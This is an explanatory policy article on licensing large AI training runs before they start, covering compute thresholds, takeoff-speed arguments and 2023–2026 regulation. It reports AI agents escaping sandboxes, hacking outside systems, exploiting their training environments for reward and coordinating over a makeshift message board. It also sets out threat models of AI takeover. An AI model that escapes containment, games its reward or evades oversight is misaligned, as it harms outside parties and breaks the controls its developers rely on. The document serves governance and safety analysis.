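# Licensing large AI training runs before they start as a defense against sudden takeover

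## What it means to license a training run

A training license is official permission that an AI developer must hold before starting a training run above a set size. A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how the model responds to any input, and the run's size is the amount of arithmetic it takes. Proposals for such a license focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Supporters worry that one of these systems could overpower human institutions before anyone had time to respond. If that can happen, a check at the point of sale may come too late, so licensing requires the check before the model exists.

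### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build a frontier model in stages. The first and usually the longest is pre-training, in which the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. A large run uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

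Post-training makes the pre-trained model useful. Developers fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower data. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training pushes it toward the attempts that score well. This stage used to take little computation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of the computation of pre-training, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Yet improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

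A company's own staff can use the finished model before anyone outside does. To release it, the company can either keep the weights on its servers and let customers send requests, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

Use is a separate stage because a model's capabilities can change after training ends. Developers can get more from a model by using more inference compute, the computation that goes into answering requests, to let it reason at length or try a problem many times. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and other models to work with, adds more capability without changing the model's weights. One request takes far less computation than a training run, but across hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute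 Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

A legislature could apply a rule at any point in this sequence: before pre-training, partway through the run, before staff use the model, before the company publishes weights or opens access, or while customers are using it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on how far American law would let the government go, considers rules at three of these points (training, the release of weights, and customer access). A training license applies at the very start, which is its appeal but also the source of most of its problems, because the regulator has to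 decide before seeing anything that follows.

### Why regulators count computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run uses. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. People often confuse training compute with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. The law-journal article compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, so FLOP per second would be the speedometer reading.

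Heim and Koessler give an example using the NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One chip running at full speed for a week, or 604,800 seconds, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The total for a training run is that figure multiplied by the number of chips and the number of weeks. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a round number often used as a threshold, a developer would need about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 53,000 of these chips for ten weeks. Real runs take longer because chips do not work at full speed throughout.

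The amount of computation a training run will use is an attractive measure because a regulator can have it early. Developers plan large runs carefully because so much money is at stake, and they can calculate the total from the model's architecture and the amount of training data before training starts. Nobody can test for a capability, such as breaking into a computer network, until the model exists.

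The amount of computation can also be checked after the run. It can be calculated from the model's specifications or from records of which chips ran and for how long, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm those records without seeing the developer's data or design. Checking is easier because few companies are involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that many steps of the AI chip supply chain are each controlled by one to three companies, whereas each of the goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, each doing only one or two a year.

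Cost further limits who needs a license. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million in chip rental at 2024 prices, excluding staff and experiments. A threshold at that level does not affect university laboratories. It will cover more firms as chips get cheaper, since the computation a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years.

Licensing training runs by the amount of compute they use makes sense only if that amount is related to danger. Researchers have found that as training compute rises, along with data and the number of weights, a model's prediction error falls smoothly and fairly predictably, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these steps is loose, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

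The step from error to capability is the worrying one for sudden takeover. Versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may well be right, but for many dangerous abilities the all-or-nothing measure is the one that matters. An attack on a network, for example, either works or it doesn't. So a regulator who knows the size of a planned run still does not know what the model will be able to do.

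The link between training compute and capability also weakens with time. The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, one-sixteenth as much, and would fall below an unchanged threshold.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and advise against using them to determine which safety measures a developer must take. A training license can follow that advice if the threshold determines only who has to apply, and a review of each application determines who gets a license. It is much less clear whether anyone can do that review well before there is a model to examine.

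### Four duties that people confuse

A company might plan to start a large training run on 1 March, finish it in July and release the model in September. The law could require four quite different things of it.

A government could require companies to give notice of a training run. A company might write in February to say that a run is coming, then start it on 1 March whether or not anyone in government has read the letter. The government would learn about the run, but the company would not need its approval to start.

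It could impose safety duties that apply before the run, such as securing the weights against theft, assessing the risks and writing down how the company will test the model during training. Belfield suggests a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear power plant operators have to make. The company may still start on 1 March if it believes it has complied, but it faces penalties later if it was wrong.

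A government could require a company to get approval before it starts a training run. If 1 March arrives without an answer, the chips stay idle, and starting anyway is an offense even if the model would have turned out harmless. Of the four duties, only this one is a training license. Belfield compares it to the rules for certain high-risk biological experiments and for rocket launches, where a regulator has to be satisfied beforehand that the risks are low.

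A law could instead require approval to release a model. The company would train as it likes, and the government would then examine the finished model and decide whether customers may have it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, works roughly this way. It would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation program and, according to the text on congress.wiki, fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying.

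If a regulator fails to act because it is slow, understaffed or fooled, a training run can go ahead under a duty of notice but not under a license. That is why developers object to licensing and why people who fear a sudden takeover want it.

A license to train is easily confused with other controls. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes an approval scheme in which developers would make a safety case for releasing a model before they begin developing it, which combines approval to train with approval to release. Engineers also use the word "license" for a technical control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would not carry out a very large training run without a cryptographic license, a digital signature from some authority. A government could use such chips to enforce a training license, but the legal duty would exist without them.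 *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out an international regime that prohibits all training above a threshold, which is a ban rather than a license because developers cannot apply for permission.

### Three pictures of takeover

In a fast takeover, an AI system goes from manageable to able to overpower humanity too quickly for anyone to respond. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which a system good enough at AI research builds a better successor, which then improves its own successor faster. The statistician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* described the fast version as taking minutes, hours or days. Fines, recalls and lawsuits are useless here because they depend on people still being able to enforce them. This is the scenario that licensing before training suits best, provided the leap happens in a run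 that needed a license. The leap could instead come from adding better software to a model the regulator approved a year earlier.

A gradual takeover has no single dangerous training run for a regulator to block. Companies, armies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and those who hold back lose ground to rivals. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes one version, in which AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, the measures drift away from what people wanted, and people slowly lose the ability to correct the course. A regulator could review each application separately and find good reason to approve them all.

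In multipolar scenarios, rival companies and states control many powerful AI systems, none strong enough to take over alone. Some people find this reassuring because the systems might keep one another in check. Others expect the rivalry itself to cause harm. Andrew Critch argued in a 2021 essay that competition among highly automated companies could push human needs out of the economy without any single system intending it. AI systems might also find it easier to bargain with each other than with people. A national license covers only developers in one country's jurisdiction, and regulators would judge models one at a time, although the danger here comes from how the models interact.

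### From 2023 to the end of 2026

The idea entered mainstream policy in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI openly called for licensing powerful frontier models that year, according to the think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Governments adopted milder rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of planned and ongoing training above a compute threshold, report how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on returning to office. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also sets a compute threshold, above which developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models and report serious incidents. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that California, New York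 and Illinois have since enacted focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

In 2026 the debate in Washington shifted to the release of models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before passing them to other trusted partners. Under one clause, the relevant section does not authorize any mandatory license for developing or releasing models, which limits what officials can draw from the order but does not stop Congress from creating a license. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, which took them out of public use, and later that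 month OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to a license in effect. Even if so, the license applies to releasing a model, not to training it. The voluntary framework was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

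Most newer proposals would not license training runs either. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump at the end of that month is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* comes closest to a training license. It would pause advanced development until a new agency had rules and model reviews in place, but Congress has not passed it. As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require a developer to get approval before starting a training run.

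## Deciding whether to stop the run or the release

Most of the American proposals of 2026 put the government's check at the release of a model. People who fear a sudden takeover think that is too late, and their argument for a check before training has five premises:

1. An AI system can gain the ability to overpower people within a single training run.
2. It can do serious harm before its developer releases it.
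3. The run that produces it needs compute on a scale that only a few organizations can reach.
4. Somebody can recognize the danger before the run begins.
5. Stopping one developer does not hand the run to another.

If a model could do no harm until customers had it, a check at release would be enough and would cost less. If a dangerous run needed little compute, developers could carry it out without a license. If nobody could tell a dangerous run from a safe one in advance, the regulator would have to approve or refuse every run. The argument for licensing depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The premises are hardly independent, and one in three may be enough to justify licensing when human control of the future is at stake.

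### Whether the danger can arrive in one run

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since the 2000s for a sudden jump in AI capabilities, often by analogy with human evolution. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, and the two lineages split only a few million years ago, but only humans have reached the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that if a modest change in brain design can make that much difference, a modest change in an AI system might too, and engineers can change software far faster than evolution changes brains.

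Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the idea as a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The effort grows slowly while human engineers do the work, but once the system does most of the work on itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, or at a steady rate if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which nobody knows how to measure directly. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

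In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, current MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. They worry about a loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, much slower than Bostrom's minutes, hours or days. A loop that lasts a year would probably pass through several generations of models, and a regulator could stop any generation that needed a licensed run.

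Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, gave the best-known reply in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at research, somebody will build one that is only fairly good at it, and people will already be using it. He also thinks the chimpanzee comparison is misleading. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so many easy gains remained until selection happened to favor something close to that ability. AI companies have been trying to build useful abilities all along, which should leave fewer easy gains.

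Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff still allows very fast change. It requires only that the world economy double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years. Yudkowsky argued, in a long exchange with Christiano in 2021, that smooth curves for economic output are little help in predicting when a particular ability will appear. Slow industries and cautious regulators might also keep AI from changing the economy much until it was too late.

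Researchers disagree about whether abilities jump with scale, and some of the jumps come from how they score tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61%. Success at the whole task rises sharply even though reliability on each step has improved by only nine points, perhaps quite smoothly. A takeover would presumably also have many steps and little room for error. This is somewhat reassuring, because testers who measured the steps could see the change coming, provided they knew which steps to measure.

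Recent measurements suggest a smooth but steep trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete alone, measured by how long they take a person. That length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, if a developer trained a new flagship model every eight months, each model could handle tasks about four times as long as its predecessor could.

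This supports a weaker premise than the one in the list. The weaker premise requires only that a run be a big step beyond the last one while the trend is steep, not a jump without precedent. It is also more useful to a regulator, because a license can limit the size of the step.

### Harm before release

A check at release makes sense for a product like a medical device, which hurts nobody while it sits in the factory. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI is different, because merely possessing a model or using it internally can endanger the public. For instance, thieves might steal the weights, or an employee might misuse an unreleased model. This argument was mostly hypothetical in 2025, but incidents in 2026 supported it.

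In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An unreleased research model was the main driver, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had missed several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI's investigation also found evidence that training had encouraged the behavior. In some cases, the training process had rewarded agents for completing a task by exploiting their environment in a way nobody intended.

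The second incident happened during training. On 20 September, an agent working on a search exercise was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October after adding safeguards. OpenAI has since described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

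Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Meta has also acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

None of this came close to a takeover, and by OpenAI's account the July agents were trying to complete the evaluation. But the premise is only that harm can come before release, which is plainly true. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

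On 28 September, after its own release check, OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The delay protected customers, but the model still existed inside the company, where both of OpenAI's incidents had begun.

A training license that covered only pre-training probably would not have prevented those incidents. The July agents ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, so any approval would have been old by then. The September agent escaped during reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. A license could have helped if it had set conditions on testing and later training, or had required fresh approval before each large reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI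 published eight days after the September escape, goes some way toward the second idea. It calls for requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but does not propose that a government approve the documents.

One proposal compares the risk to a lab leak, in which a pathogen can infect people outside the laboratory even if nobody sold it or meant any harm. Larger runs would require stricter precautions. Developers could evaluate smaller models after training, but before their outputs reached people or vulnerable computer systems. Independent inspectors would test larger models during training and could pause a run if they saw evidence of danger. The largest runs would be prohibited unless a supermajority of an expert board found the safety case convincing and every participating government agreed.

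The analogy is more accurate about where the danger lies than about when it appears. Biologists usually know which pathogen they are storing, but an AI model starts as random numbers and may become dangerous partway through training. This is why the proposal calls for inspectors during the run as well as a license before it, and it is also a reason to doubt that a license alone would be enough.

### Takeoff without a bigger run

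The physicist Aguirre (2025) makes a strong case for controlling compute in *How to not build AGI*. The only known way to make powerful general AI is to run enormous computations, and the chips for that are scarce, expensive and hard to make, rather like enriched uranium. But anyone can copy software, change it or send it abroad at almost no cost.

Better software weakens any fixed threshold over time, perhaps a little faster than if its efficiency doubled every nine months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Some advances come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator can lower a threshold to follow a steady trend, but an advance like the transformer might come with little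 warning.

The worst case for a compute gate is a takeoff that happens entirely in software, on chips the developer already owns. In a 2025 essay for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analyzed this case using *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research they do per month. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If *r* is 2, each doubling of total research effort takes half as long as the one before. The first might take a year, the next six months and the next three, so the whole series would fit inside two years, until some physical limit stopped it. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

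The usual objection is that research needs experiments and experiments need chips, so a million AI researchers sharing the same cluster would spend much of their time waiting. This is a serious objection, but AI researchers could also get more from each experiment by choosing better ones. Anthropic has tested something close to this by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's judgment matched the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

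Even if the supply of chips limits how fast AI can improve itself, a license might never apply to that process. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that Anthropic has described a future of full self-improvement in which compute alone sets the pace. Progress in that future would depend on a company's total compute, but a license applies to the size of one run. A company could do thousands of small experiments without needing permission, then use what it learned to train a much better model just below the licensing threshold.

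A legislature could try to regulate self-improvement directly, but Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone has a workable definition. A definition would have to settle whether an engineer using a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline counts, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best result. Although Lorica is skeptical of new regulation in general, the objection holds up well here. It helps explain why people keep returning to compute, which they can at least count.

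Scher and colleagues accept that compute limits alone will not be enough, and their draft treaty would also restrict some AI research. They point out that licensing would still help, because the first model able to automate AI research would probably come from a very large run, which a regulator could block. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. More generally, a check on training does not cover capability gains from inference and scaffolding.

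### How much AI already speeds up AI research

A gate is therefore most useful before AI can do most AI research, and people disagree about how close that point is.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reported from the company's October securities filing that daily code per engineer had passed 45 times its 2024 level.

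By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

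The two accounts may be closer than they look. Writing 45 times as much code does not mean making 45 times as much progress, because coding is only part of the work. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The 26% figure also rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind leader, said in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless a lot changed in six weeks.

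The October finding is the encouraging one for a licensing regime, because if extra compute explains the best results, limiting compute would still slow progress. But if Anthropic's trend continues, a company that is less than twice as fast today could be several times as fast within a year or two, and new laws often take that long to take effect.

### Recognizing the danger beforehand

Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and they conclude that governments should set conservative limits instead of waiting. Their argument supports a ban, but it is awkward for supporters of licensing, because licensing depends on someone being able to read an application and tell a dangerous run from a safe one.

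OpenAI's September incident shows how such a reading could go wrong. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company said afterward. To catch that error, a regulator reviewing the document in August would have needed to find a network fault that OpenAI's own engineers had missed. Reading a model's written reasoning does not solve the problem either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's actual motives.

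Evidence from earlier and smaller models is more promising. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after July while it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved. A regulator could require the same of every company. Lorica, though skeptical, thinks it practical in principle to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

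This approach relies on danger showing itself in small ways first, so it works better if Christiano is right than if Yudkowsky is. The July break-in looks like the kind of early sign that Christiano's view predicts. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the people who investigated the break-in for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. But OpenAI's staff had access to earlier signs and let the evaluation continue. An outside reviewer with no product to ship might have judged those signs differently, which favors outside approval, at least at a stage when there is something to examine.

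Before pre-training, a reviewer can examine little beyond the developer's plans, its earlier models and the compute budget. Before a large reinforcement learning run, the reviewer can also test the pre-trained model. If a legislature could require approval at only one of these points, the later one would give the reviewer better evidence and would be closer to the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened. The advantage of the earlier one is that no dangerous weights exist yet for anyone to steal.

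### Whether a rival does the run instead

A company that stops on its own has good reason to worry about its competitors. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though the rivals might be hard to persuade (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Later that month OpenAI paused anyway, for the second time in three months, and said it expected to "hit pause" again (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Companies can therefore survive brief pauses. But these lasted days or weeks, and each followed an embarrassing incident, so they are weak evidence that a company would hold back for a year because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

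A license works better here than voluntary restraint because it binds every developer in the country. The effect of a refusal depends on the reason for it. If one company's security is poor, refusing it leaves the run to a company with better security, which is roughly what the public would want. If the run itself is too dangerous, the regulator has to refuse every applicant, including the one with the best record, which amounts to a ban on runs of that kind.

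The premise is much weaker across borders. Aguirre observes that developers can generally avoid a local ban by moving, and concludes that governments need international agreements. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States might lose its lead in about six months if it paused alone. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has argued the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in a way that others can verify. A national license could provide part of what that option requires, since a government that cannot stop its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation.

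### What the gate is worth in each scenario

If a fast takeover begins inside a very large training run, licensing runs before they start is worth more than any other tool a legislature has, because the others apply only after the system exists. Almost all of that value depends on the regulator being cautious. A regulator who cannot tell which run is dangerous has to refuse many that would have been safe, and the public loses the benefits of those models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their own plan and think the plan is worth it. Someone who puts the chance of a sudden takeover at one in a thousand rather than one in ten could reasonably disagree.

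If software progress drives a fast takeover, licensing large training runs helps only until the first model that can automate most AI research. Anthropic's figures suggest that this period may be short, while Google DeepMind's October report suggests that there is still some time. Once such a model exists, licensing would do little on its own, and the regulator would also need some control over what companies do with the models and chips they already have.

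Licensing training runs would catch much less in a gradual takeover, since each application may look reasonable. Rules on release and use apply more directly to the decisions by which companies and governments hand over control, and a simple notice requirement would provide much of the same information for less money. But licensing would also create an agency with trained staff and the legal power to refuse applications. Christiano's gradual path is steep enough that a legislature that waited for clear trouble might not have time to create one.

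In a multipolar world, a strict license would probably reduce the number of frontier developers. That would make a joint pause easier to arrange, but it would also leave more power with each remaining company. The July incident does not support some people's hope that rival AI systems will keep one another in check, since OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board as they moved through the company's network. But those agents came from one company and were working on the same kind of task, so their behavior is weak evidence of how rivals would act. A regulator would have to test models from competing companies together to learn how they behave toward each other, and it would have no opportunity to do that when reviewing an application to train a single model.

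## Setting the amount of compute that requires a license

A law that licenses training runs must specify how much compute requires a license. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous run can start without review, and if it is too low, the agency spends its time on harmless projects while their developers wait. Starting thresholds in published proposals and laws range from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. Much of that difference arises because drafters want the threshold to serve different purposes.

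### What the existing numbers trigger

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds in proposals for international control of AI hardware. Four proposals give figures: the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI; Aguirre's plan; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues; and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table lists them with the laws and bills that use a compute threshold.

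| FLOP | Who uses it | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues (draft treaty) | Inspectors must approve the run before it starts |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training runs |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act (in force) | Notice, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports |
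| 10^25 | Miotti; Aguirre (proposals) | License |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah (proposal) | Ban |
| 10^25 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Pause until a new agency has rules and reviews in place |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Notice, security reports, test results |
| 10^26 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (US bill) | Federal evaluation, with daily fines for deploying without it |
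| 10^27 | Miotti; Aguirre | Ban |

The figure 10^25 appears in four rows of the table, with consequences ranging from extra paperwork to a ban. A threshold that triggers only a letter to the government can be low, because a false alarm does little harm. A ban that catches a harmless model deprives the public of that model, so one would expect bans to have the highest thresholds. Miotti and Aguirre follow that pattern, with a license at 10^25 and a ban a hundred times higher. MIRI's ban, however, starts at a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold.

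### The reasons behind the numbers

The EU's legislators settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations at the end of 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model, took about 2.1 × 10^25, so the threshold was just below the best models of the day. A model above it is presumed to pose "systemic risk," though its developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists developers' resulting duties, which began to apply in August 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

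Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, about five times GPT-4's total, so it required developers to report the next generation of models but not existing ones. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed the threshold, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a small model with detailed knowledge of viruses could be more worrying than a large general-purpose one.

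Scher and colleagues at MIRI give the most developed reasoning. They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation it took, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they base their thresholds on models people already use. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and runs below that size would need no permission. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned. That limit is just below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

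They give two reasons for setting the limit below the frontier. First, a limit that is too high might allow the training run that ends human control, while one that is too low would only deprive people of some useful models for a while. Second, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP some years from now will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with 10^24 today, so the limit needs a margin. As precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships they already had.

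The separate limit of 10^23 covers existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24, and anyone could download many of them. Inspectors cannot stop people from running those models, but they might stop someone from training one much further.

Scher and colleagues describe all these figures as guesses, and experience since 2025 suggests that the ban starts well below the amount of compute that would be dangerous with 2025 algorithms. Developers have trained dozens of models with more than ten times as much compute as the ban allows. Some of those models have broken into computer systems, but none has come close to overpowering anyone. The main argument for 10^24 is therefore that it leaves a safety margin, and the size of that margin depends on how fast algorithms improve.

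Aguirre and Miotti would also limit processing speed, Aguirre to 10^20 FLOP per second and Miotti to 10^19. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 116 days at Aguirre's limit and more than three years at Miotti's. A speed limit therefore determines how much warning a government would have if a developer ignored the limit on total compute.

### Checking MIRI's one-week figure

The treaty also backs MIRI's lowest threshold with a limit on hardware. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s (an NVIDIA AI chip), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues write that they would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP.

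An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

16 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

That assumes the chips run at full speed, which they don't in practice. Scher and colleagues assume half speed, which would double the time to 14.6 days. But they also assume the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, so the two adjustments cancel out. Their figure is right for 8-bit training, but 16-bit training would take about two weeks.

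An owner of 16 chips could pass the approval threshold fairly easily, but reaching the ban at 10^24 would take 100 times as long, which is two years in 8-bit or four in 16-bit.

### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

The number in a statute stays the same until somebody amends it, while better algorithms and data keep cutting the compute that a given capability takes. A simple formula shows the effect:

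effective limit = limit × 2^(t/d)

Here *t* is the time since the limit took effect, and *d* is the halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall by half. If *d* is 8 months, three years contains 4.5 halvings, which reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 23. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer who trains right at the limit after three years would get a model as capable as one that would have needed about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. That is more than double the level at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training altogether.

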